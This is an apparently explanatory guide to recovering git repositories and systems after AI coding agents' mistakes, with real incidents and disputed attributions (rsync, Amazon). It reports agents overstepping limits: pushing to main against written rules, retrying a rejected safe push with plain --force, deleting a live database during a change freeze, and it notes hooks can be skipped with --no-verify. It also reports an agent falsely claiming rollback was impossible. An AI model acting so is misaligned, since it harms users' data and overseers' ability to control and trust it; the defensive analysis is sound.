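In a full clone, these commands would have restored the configuration file. Git's *Shallow commits* explains why a shallow clone behaves differently: the oldest commit in it does have a parent, but git pretends that it has none. A revert needs the parent because that is the version it restores. With no parent, git treated the commit as if it had created the entire project, and compared these versions:

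| Version | In a full clone | In the shallow clone |
|---|---|---|
| Base | All files, with broken YAML | All files, with broken YAML |
| Current | The same | The same |
| Parent | All files, with working YAML | No files |
| After the revert | One file changes back | Every file disappears |

Because every file matched the base, git restored the parent's state. The parent contained none of the files, so git deleted them without a conflict and reported success. The resulting commits removed 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other.

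The `--no-commit` option let Claude inspect the result before committing, but it committed without looking. `git diff --cached --stat` would have listed all the deletions. The developer was running Claude Code in a mode where a classifier checks whether each shell command is safe. The classifier allowed these commands, probably because each was ordinary by itself and the danger came from the state of the clone.

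Claude then switched to full clones, restored both repositories, and told the developer afterwards. No data was permanently lost. However, Claude hadn't checked whether the deletion commits had triggered any deployments, and one had started a production deployment on Vercel, which hosted the live site. The site stayed up because the empty repository failed to build, and Vercel keeps serving the previous version when a build fails. The developer attributed this to luck, because a successful build could have replaced the site.

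Automated build jobs often use shallow clones, so an agent asked to revert something from inside one could easily make the same mistake. This command checks for the problem, and should print `false` before anyone reverts:

```
git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository
```

If it prints `true`, `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the missing history.

### Correct reverts that broke the rules

After the incident, the developer at Karakun wrote rules for the agent, including one that required changes to the main branch to go through a pull request. In a routine task, the agent obeyed and created a branch. The developer then told it that a bad commit on main had taken production down, the team was stuck, and it had to fix the problem immediately. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed straight to main.

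A team that allows direct pushes in emergencies relies on the agent being right when people have the least time to check. Both pushes could be defended as reasonable exceptions because they were correct reverts that the agent had verified, but the agent in the original incident was also trying to repair a broken main branch quickly. Seven runs are too few to estimate the rate (anything from about 4% to 71% would fit), but they show that a written rule doesn't reliably prevent such a push.

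The developer then added a hook that runs before each push and blocks the push if the environment shows that an agent started the process. The hook also catches pushes made from inside a script, which a filter on the agent's commands would miss. The broken YAML had reached the main branches through such a push. In each of six more emergency runs, the agent pushed its fix to a branch and waited for approval.

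The hook had an override that only the developer was meant to use. In twelve more runs, the agent never used it, even when the prompt gave it full authority and said the developer was on a flight. An agent could still skip the hook with `--no-verify`. Branch protection on the server is stronger, especially if the agent has separate credentials that cannot bypass it.

### Force-pushes and copies that bring bad commits back

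Two weeks after the deletions, the same developer saw Claude bypass a different safeguard in another repository. Claude amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`, which overwrites the shared branch only if the branch still matches the local record of it. Git rejected the push because that record was out of date. Claude immediately tried again with plain `--force`, which succeeded. The push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit, so nothing was lost.

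The safer option, `--force-with-lease`, can also discard new commits. Its check relies on the local record of the shared branch, which an editor or an agent may update by fetching in the background without anyone reading the new commits. When the Karakun developer tested this, `--force-with-lease` discarded two commits. Adding `--force-if-includes` makes git also check that the local branch has incorporated the latest shared commit.

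Even a careful force-push may not last if an agent is still running. Bob is an autonomous agent whose repository holds its own task files, notes and code. In March 2026, Bob committed and pushed 11,632 file deletions, about 1.3 million lines, according to its account, *When an Agent Deletes Itself* (2026). The account attributes the deletions to a pre-commit checking tool that had left files marked as deleted although they were still on disk. Erik, the person responsible for Bob, reset the branch to a good commit and force-pushed it.

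Bob's automatic loop kept running, and its local copy still had the bad commit. At its next session it ran an ordinary `git push`, which brought the deletions back to the shared branch. Git accepted the push because the good commit was an ancestor of Bob's version, so Bob appeared to be adding new work to it. Erik had to switch off branch protection and reset the branch a second time, and also reset Bob's local copy.

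A revert would have avoided this failure by adding a commit that Bob's copy lacked. Git would then have rejected Bob's push until Bob had fetched and merged the revert. If a team needs a reset, it should stop every running agent first, then reset the agents' copies before restarting them.

Bob now has a check for commits removed from the shared branch. Before a push, the check fetches the branch and compares the last two positions recorded for it. If the older position isn't in the newer one's history, somebody has removed commits, and the check blocks the push. Because it compares only the last two positions, a later fetch of ordinary new commits could hide the removal.

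### A backup branch that changed with the original

Rewriting a repository's full history is riskier than a reset because it can affect every branch. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a project that existed only on the developer's machine. The developer told Claude Code to remove a file completely from the history. Claude created a backup branch and ran `git-filter-repo` with `--force` to bypass the tool's safety check.

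The project should have had about 32 commits afterwards, but it had seven. Two of the operations had interacted in a way that Claude hadn't tested. Claude couldn't restore the history from the backup branch because the tool had rewritten it too, so both branches pointed to the same commit. The tool had also deleted the old commits.

A backup has to be outside the repository that the tool will rewrite. This command puts every branch and tag into a single file in the parent folder:

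```
git bundle create ../shop-backup.bundle --all
```

The developer recovered most of the files in a few hours from Claude Code's session logs, which contained the text of files that Claude had written, edited or read. No single kind of log entry was complete, but combining the different kinds worked much better than relying on one.

Recovering the commits took three more days and required a new tool. The tool extracts the recorded commands, uses a model to decide which ones to repeat, and runs them in order. The developer tested it three times on each of three projects with a known history. In eight of the nine runs, the files matched the originals exactly. The commit IDs also matched, as long as the author and time zone settings were the same.

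Replaying the logs works only if Claude Code built the whole project. In Ana's shop, where people also edit the code, the logs would have too many gaps. Anyone who replays a log should do it on a machine without real credentials, since the recorded commands might include a push or a change to a live database.

### The limits of tool checkpoints

Many coding tools save checkpoints, snapshots that let a developer return to an earlier point in a session. These are convenient for undoing an agent's last few edits, especially uncommitted ones, but they are a poor substitute for commits. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* found that Claude Code's snapshots omitted some files and held outdated versions of others.

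Cursor stores checkpoints locally and separately from git, according to a staff reply in Razumovskiy's *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (2026), so Ben can't use a checkpoint stored on Ana's laptop. Restoring one wouldn't remove a commit her agent had already pushed.

Razumovskiy lost uncommitted changes to 45 files during a session of about two and a half hours. While the agent was only reading code, something ran `git stash`, which sets uncommitted edits aside, and the agent carried on in a clean copy. Razumovskiy suspected the checkpoints, but Cursor's staff said that checkpoints don't use git and that this looked like a bug in a different internal operation.

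The reflog showed the time of the reset. Someone had since deleted the stash entry, but git stores a stash as a commit and hadn't yet cleaned this one up, so `git fsck --dangling` found it. A plain `git reset --hard` would have left no such commit. Cursor's staff advised committing often during long sessions, which also gives the team something to revert to.

### Infrastructure and databases

Some teams keep their server configuration in git and have a program apply it automatically, an arrangement called GitOps. Reverting a commit can then repair the servers as well as the code, though the revert alone is not always enough.

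*How I took down prod* describes an incident on 29 June 2026 in a Kubernetes system. An agent decided that a block of configuration was a duplicate, deleted it and pushed the commit before the developer could stop it. The block was the root configuration, which told the deployment program, Flux, what to run. Flux was set to remove anything that wasn't in git, so it deleted its own root configuration and lost control of the other services.

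A commit four minutes later restored the file in git, but Flux could no longer act on it. The developer had to apply the configuration to the servers by hand, then wait about 90 seconds for Flux to take over again. The whole recovery took only about 11 minutes because git held a complete description of what should have been running. If the agent had deleted a disk with customers' files on it, reapplying the configuration would presumably have created an empty disk.

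Databases are harder to revert because their contents keep changing. Suppose an agent's script corrupts a shop's prices at noon, and the team restores the previous night's backup at three. The prices are right again, but the day's orders are gone. The team would do better to restore the backup to a separate database and copy only the prices across, or to use a database log to recreate the state just before noon. Either way, someone must have set up the backups before the incident.

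An agent may also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the app-building service Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the false claim delayed the recovery.

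Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from an agent. The hosting service's backup page or support staff would be a better source. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode for the agent.

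## Reported cleanups where the record was missing, misleading or disputed

Unlike the invented example of Ana's shop, the cases below are real. In each, people had to repair something while the record of who or what had caused it was unclear, wrong or disputed. The accounts of a mass deletion and a series of unexplained resets come from the developers involved. The evidence about rsync, a file-copying program, includes public commits, release notes and statements from its maintainer. The evidence about Amazon's outages comes only from press reports and the company's replies.

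### An unrequested deletion of 876 files

A developer opened VS Code and found that git was tracking only seven files. A commit from 03:33 that morning had deleted 876 files, or 181,122 lines, from the repository, although the files were still on disk. The commit message was "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files".

The commit came from a session about adding an SSH feature to an audio transcription tool, and nobody had asked for a cleanup. The developer had Claude read the stored session transcripts, which contained no `git rm` command and no discussion of deleting anything.

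The transcripts and the developer's setup pointed to a different explanation. Ten Claude Code sessions were working in the same copy of the repository, so they shared one index, the file behind git's staging area, which lists unchanged files as well as edited ones. The developer had also set up hooks so that Claude's work would always get committed. Together they produced the deletion:

1. Some time between 03:29 and 03:33 the index disappeared or became corrupted.
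2. Claude edited a file, and a hook ran `git add` on it. Git found no index and created a new one that listed only this file.
3. The session ended, and another hook committed whatever was in the index. Git treated every file that wasn't listed as deleted.
4. A language model read the resulting changes and wrote a message describing them.

The explanation for the missing index is the least certain part. The developer thinks one session's git command briefly removed the file while another session was using it. But git replaces the index by renaming a finished copy over the old one, so the file should normally never be missing. The sessions ran in a Docker container that shared the project folder with the host machine, and replacing a file this way may be less reliable in a shared folder than on a local disk. The transcripts could show which commands each session ran, but not what happened to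 the file in those four minutes.

The commit message described the changes correctly and still made an accident look like housekeeping. Someone skimming the history for trouble would probably have passed over it. A search for deletions is safer than a search for suspicious messages:

```
git log --diff-filter=D --shortstat --format='%h %ad %an: %s'
```

This lists the commits that deleted files and how many files each one deleted.

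The recovery was easy and didn't depend on knowing who had made the commit. The developer checked out the files from the commit before it. During the repair, an existing check stopped the developer from committing a `.env` file, a settings file that often contains passwords.

An agent's trailer on the bad commit would have correctly identified the session that committed the damaged index, but this would not have helped much, because any of the ten sessions could have damaged it. Reverting that session's other work would have removed the SSH feature and left the hooks able to damage the index again.

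The transcripts did affect what the developer changed afterwards. Claude hadn't tried to delete files, so a rule against deleting them would have been useless. Instead, the staging hook now compares the index with the latest commit and rebuilds the index if more than half the files are missing. The committing hook rejects any commit that deletes more than ten files and has more deletions than additions. A similar limit would have stopped the deletions in the Karakun incident. The developer also plans to give each session its own worktree, a separate working folder with its own index, so that sessions no longer share one.

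### Hard resets blamed on Claude Code

On 29 March 2026, a Hacker News post titled *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) linked to a bug report. Something was running a hard reset in a user's repository every ten minutes, discarding uncommitted changes to tracked files. The report named Claude Code as the cause.

The evidence looked thorough. The next day it appeared in a blog post by Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, the same autonomous agent whose loop had once pushed its own deletions back to a shared branch. Bob presented Claude Code's responsibility as established, but none of the evidence identified the program:

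| Evidence | Why it didn't settle the question |
|---|---|
| More than 95 reflog entries, exactly ten minutes apart | The reflog records the reset but not the program behind it |
| A test edit disappeared on schedule | Any program running the reset would have this effect |
| Lock files appeared in git's folder at the same moments | Any program using git creates them |
| Monitoring found Claude Code but no git process | A git command can start and finish between two checks |
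| Claude Code's program file contained code for fetching from the remote | Fetching doesn't discard edits |

The monitoring seemed to be the strongest point, since it suggested that Claude Code was changing the repository from inside its own process. But it checked for git processes only every tenth of a second. A commenter called kccqzy pointed out that this is too slow, and suggested replacing `git` with a wrapper that logs each call and then runs the real program. A simple version would be:

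```
#!/bin/sh
echo "$(date) $(ps -o args= -p $PPID): git $*" >> "$HOME/git-calls.log"
exec /usr/bin/git "$@"
```

The developer saves this as `git` in a folder that comes first in the command search path. Each line of the log then gives the time, the program that called git and the command. The log misses programs that call git by its full path or change the repository through a library.

About three hours after the post, a commenter called Jarred wrote that he had investigated and that Claude Code has no code that runs this reset. He guessed that the user had set up a repeating prompt or a scheduled task. Within half a day of the post, the author of the bug report found that the cause was instead a tool they had built, which was running on the machine for testing and was configured to point at the project folder. Each time the tool checked the remote repository, it reset the folder to match.

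It had been reasonable to suspect Claude Code. In the same discussion, the developer jeswin described Claude running hard resets after failing to resolve conflicts, despite written instructions not to. Cursor itself had apparently caused the reset described in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*. All these cases had similar symptoms, and the reflog would not have helped tell them apart.

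An easier test would have been to quit Claude Code, edit a file and wait ten minutes. If the edit still disappeared, something else was resetting the folder.

Attribution mattered more here than in the 876-file deletion because the resets were still happening. Git has no copy of edits that were never staged or committed, so there was no commit to revert, and the only way to prevent further losses was to stop the program responsible. Removing Claude Code would not have stopped the resets. The user needed to know which process on their machine was running them, rather than who had written any commit, so a trailer or signature would not have helped.

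### The rsync change that Claude tidied up

rsync copies files between machines, and many backup systems rely on it. On 20 May 2026 its maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, released version 3.4.3 to fix six security flaws. It also broke some backups, particularly certain setups that used rsync's server mode and incremental copying, according to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*.

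The press report *'Please do not vibe f–- up this software'* describes how users looked through the history for an explanation and found dozens of commits since version 3.4.1 credited to both Tridgell and Claude. The report's title comes from a GitHub issue opened on 30 May that contained no bug report. The issue drew more than 300 comments, including drawings of violence against the maintainer.

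In an often-cited commit, *zero all new memory from allocations*, Tridgell (2026) changed rsync to fill newly allocated memory with zeros. The commit, dated 22 April, lists Tridgell as the author and has a co-author trailer for Claude Opus 4.6. On Hacker News, GodelNumbering described it as written with Claude and as a good example of what a language model overlooks, because zeroing adds a lot of work when rsync needs a lot of memory.

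Tridgell replied that the change was his own idea and work. He had received a security report about code that read past the end of an array. If a similar bug occurred again, he wanted rsync to read a zero, which would normally just crash it, rather than a leftover address, which could be more dangerous. He had later asked Claude to tidy up a series of commits, and Claude added its trailer to this one, as it does whenever it modifies a commit.

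The commit can't confirm Tridgell's account, because its trailer would look the same if Claude had written every line. But his account is probably true, since he was there and was accepting responsibility for a change that had turned out badly when he could have let readers blame Claude. Unlike VS Code's false Copilot credits, this trailer recorded something the tool had done. Readers wrongly assumed that a co-author must have written the code.

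rsync's release notes list the memory change under 3.4.2, released on 28 April, so it too predates 3.4.3. Version 3.4.4 reverted it.

### How rsync's maintainers found and fixed the regressions

The maintainers found the broken cases through users' bug reports. On Hacker News, Tiberium listed suspect commits alongside matching open issues. The first four commits account for six issues, and rsync's release notes for 3.4.4 list fixes for all six. Such a match is more useful than a trailer because it connects a commit to a reproducible fault.

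At least one trailer probably did point to a real regression. AlmaLinux's *import UBI rsync-3.4.4-1.el10_2* includes a security change that lists Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author. According to its commit message, building rsync will fail on a Linux system without a particular header file, which is safer than silently leaving out the protection. Version 3.4.4 checks for the file first, which fixed the build on older systems. So the build failure seems to have been a deliberate choice that caused problems for some users. The trailer doesn't show whether Tridgell or Claude made that choice.

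Version 3.4.4 came out on 8 June, 19 days after the release that broke the backups. Apart from the memory change, its notes mostly describe new fixes rather than reverts. One fix made relative backup directories work again in server mode on systems that can confine them safely. Reverting the security work would have reopened the flaws that work had closed.

Reverting by trailer would have carried the same danger. According to *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), a statistical study of the project's releases, 28 of the 34 commits in version 3.4.3 involved Claude. Removing all 28 would have undone most of a security release. It would probably have fixed some backups but restored vulnerabilities that attackers could by then read about in the release notes.

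On its website, rsync (2026) doesn't mention AI in its explanation. It attributes the breakage to a test suite that was too narrow and to the secrecy of a security release, which prevented wide testing beforehand. In a post called "rsync and outrage", which Linuxiac quotes, Tridgell acknowledged that Claude had helped with parts of a new test suite, with cross-checks from Codex and Gemini. He said he had designed the suite and reviewed all of it. He also wrote that the broken setups were valid but uncommon, and that neither the existing tests nor his manual tests had covered them.

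Some critics suspected that the old tests would have caught problems that the new AI-assisted tests missed. When somebody ran the tests from 3.4.1 against 3.4.3, all of them passed, which supports the maintainers' explanation. This check didn't require knowing who had written what.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the trailers sped up the repair. The trailers did make it easy to start an argument about authorship, which Tridgell had to answer while working on the fixes.

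### A count of rsync's bugs

The argument also raised the question of whether the releases with Claude's commits had more bugs than usual. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* compared them with 35 earlier releases, using bugs from GitHub, rsync's older bug tracker and the mailing list. Bugs in the older tracker name a version. The study assigned all others to the latest release at the time of the report. It then calculated the number of bugs per ten commits for each release.

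| Release | Bugs | Commits | Commits with Claude | Bugs per 10 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3.4.1 | 102 | 9 | 0 | 113.33 |
| 3.4.2 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 3.4.3 | 23 | 34 | 28 | 6.76 |

The two releases with Claude's commits average 3.78 bugs per 10 commits. The study compared this average with that of every possible pair of the 35 earlier releases, and 271 of the 595 pairs (46%) had an average at least as high. Each of the two releases also fell within the middle half of the earlier ones. The study concludes that the two releases were ordinary and that the complaints had no statistical support.

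The result counts against the claim that the history is clear evidence of Claude making rsync worse, but the test could hardly have detected harm. Version 3.4.1, which has an extreme bug rate, appears in 34 of the 595 pairs (5.7%), and each of those pairs averages more than 56 bugs per 10 commits. Claude's releases would therefore have needed about 57 bugs per 10 commits, 15 times their actual average, to rank in the top 5%.

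Version 3.4.1's rate results mostly from the counting rule. That version came out one day after 3.4.0, had only nine commits, and was the latest release for 15 months. Most bugs people reported in that time counted against it, including any that 3.4.0 or an earlier version had introduced. The study presents it as a badly broken release that nobody complained about because there was no AI to blame. A commenter on Hacker News noticed the problem with the rule.

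The short life of the newer releases biases the comparison in Claude's favour. Version 3.4.2 was the latest release for only 22 days, so people had little time to report bugs in it. Version 3.4.3 had 23 reported bugs in at most 19 days before 3.4.4 replaced it, which is more than one a day, compared with about one every five days for 3.4.1. The publicity will have encouraged people to report bugs in 3.4.3, so the daily rate isn't a fair measure either.

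The comparison also depends on whether 3.4.1 is included and whether the mean or the median is used. The mean rate for the earlier releases is 7.59, about twice Claude's 3.78, but it falls to 4.48 without 3.4.1. The median is only 1.67, and the rate for 3.4.3 is about four times that. Nine earlier releases had worse rates than 3.4.3, so it was a fairly bad release but not an exceptional one.

The study also doesn't trace any bug to a commit, because its method works on whole releases. It therefore can't compare Claude's commits with Tridgell's, and such a comparison would count Tridgell's memory change as Claude's because of its trailer. A better study would trace each confirmed bug to the commit that introduced it, then use session logs to establish what the tool did in that commit. It would also have to allow for the difficulty of each change, since security fixes in old code are risky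 whoever writes them.

Tridgell said a flood of security reports, many of them AI-generated, had forced him to change a lot of code quickly. Other projects saw the same increase. In the discussion of GodelNumbering's comment, a maintainer posted counts of the security fixes in each minor release of the Go programming language, which total 14 for all of 2024 and 37 for the first half of 2026. AI may have contributed to rsync's regressions by finding flaws that needed urgent fixes, even if it wrote none of the faulty lines, and a commit trailer cannot record that kind of contribution.

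### Amazon's outages and "GenAI-assisted changes"

Anyone can examine rsync's commits, but Amazon's are private. A dispute about what AI did there comes down to whose description to believe.

A dispute over Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, began in February 2026 after the Financial Times reported, according to GeekWire, that Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, AWS. A senior employee told the newspaper, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon replied that there had been one very limited disruption, in December, to a single service that shows customers their spending. It attributed that disruption to misconfigured access controls and called the report of another AWS outage entirely false.

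The two descriptions of the December disruption could both be correct. An agent may have made the harmful change, as the employee said, because somebody had given it too much access, as Amazon said. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't explained who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered agents' access.

In early March, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that one lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

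The Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of AI's role in the incidents. The Financial Times said it had seen two versions of a briefing for an internal Amazon meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved an AI tool, and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

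| Subject | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | A factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool |
| The meeting | A "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |
| New rules | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues | No such requirement |

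The accounts contradict each other on some points, such as whether Amazon introduced the approval rule. But their statements about AI's role cover different periods. The briefing reportedly described several months, while Amazon's published reply is about outages within one week. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to a longer series of incidents even if only one incident in that week involved an AI tool.

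The two sides also use different categories. "GenAI-assisted" can include a change that an engineer typed after asking a tool what to do, whereas "AI-written code" excludes it. Amazon said the cause of the one incident was unrelated to AI, as Last Week in AWS notes, although the engineer had followed an AI tool's advice. Amazon may have reasoned that the wiki was wrong and that a person reading it directly could have made the same mistake.

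Commit records wouldn't resolve this even if Amazon published them. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot which tax setting to use, gets a wrong answer and changes the setting herself. Every field in her commit is accurate, but none shows that AI was involved. A saved conversation would show where the advice came from, but the team would have to know to look for it.

Internal documents quoted by CNBC suggest that Amazon's managers were concerned about AI, but don't show that it caused any particular outage. According to Roytburg, Dave Treadwell, the executive who runs the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most important parts of the site. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but gave no data that outsiders could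 check (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*).

The OECD database entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) states that AI-assisted code caused outages in both the store and AWS. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Amazon denies that AI wrote any of the code and that the March incidents involved AWS. A researcher who counted incidents from this database would include the outages as a confirmed case of faulty AI code, though the public evidence doesn't support that classification.

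The reports by Roytburg and Rogelberg don't explain how engineers restored the site or what they reversed, so we can't tell whether better records of AI use would have shortened the six-hour outage. If a faulty deployment was the only cause, rolling it back would normally have been enough.

### Evidence that missing marks cause delays

No published post-mortem seems to blame a slow recovery on a missing agent mark. In the closest case, the owner of the resetting tool spent time investigating Claude Code, but that delay came from suspecting the wrong program.

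This could mean that such delays are rare, or that they are hard to notice. A team that never learns an agent was involved won't report that a commit trailer would have helped, and companies keep many post-mortems private.

A post-mortem could provide better evidence by recording separately how long it took to restore service, find the faulty change, and find any related changes by the same agent. Missing attribution marks should matter most for the last of these. That search may continue for days after service is restored, so an account that gives only the length of the outage could omit the delay.
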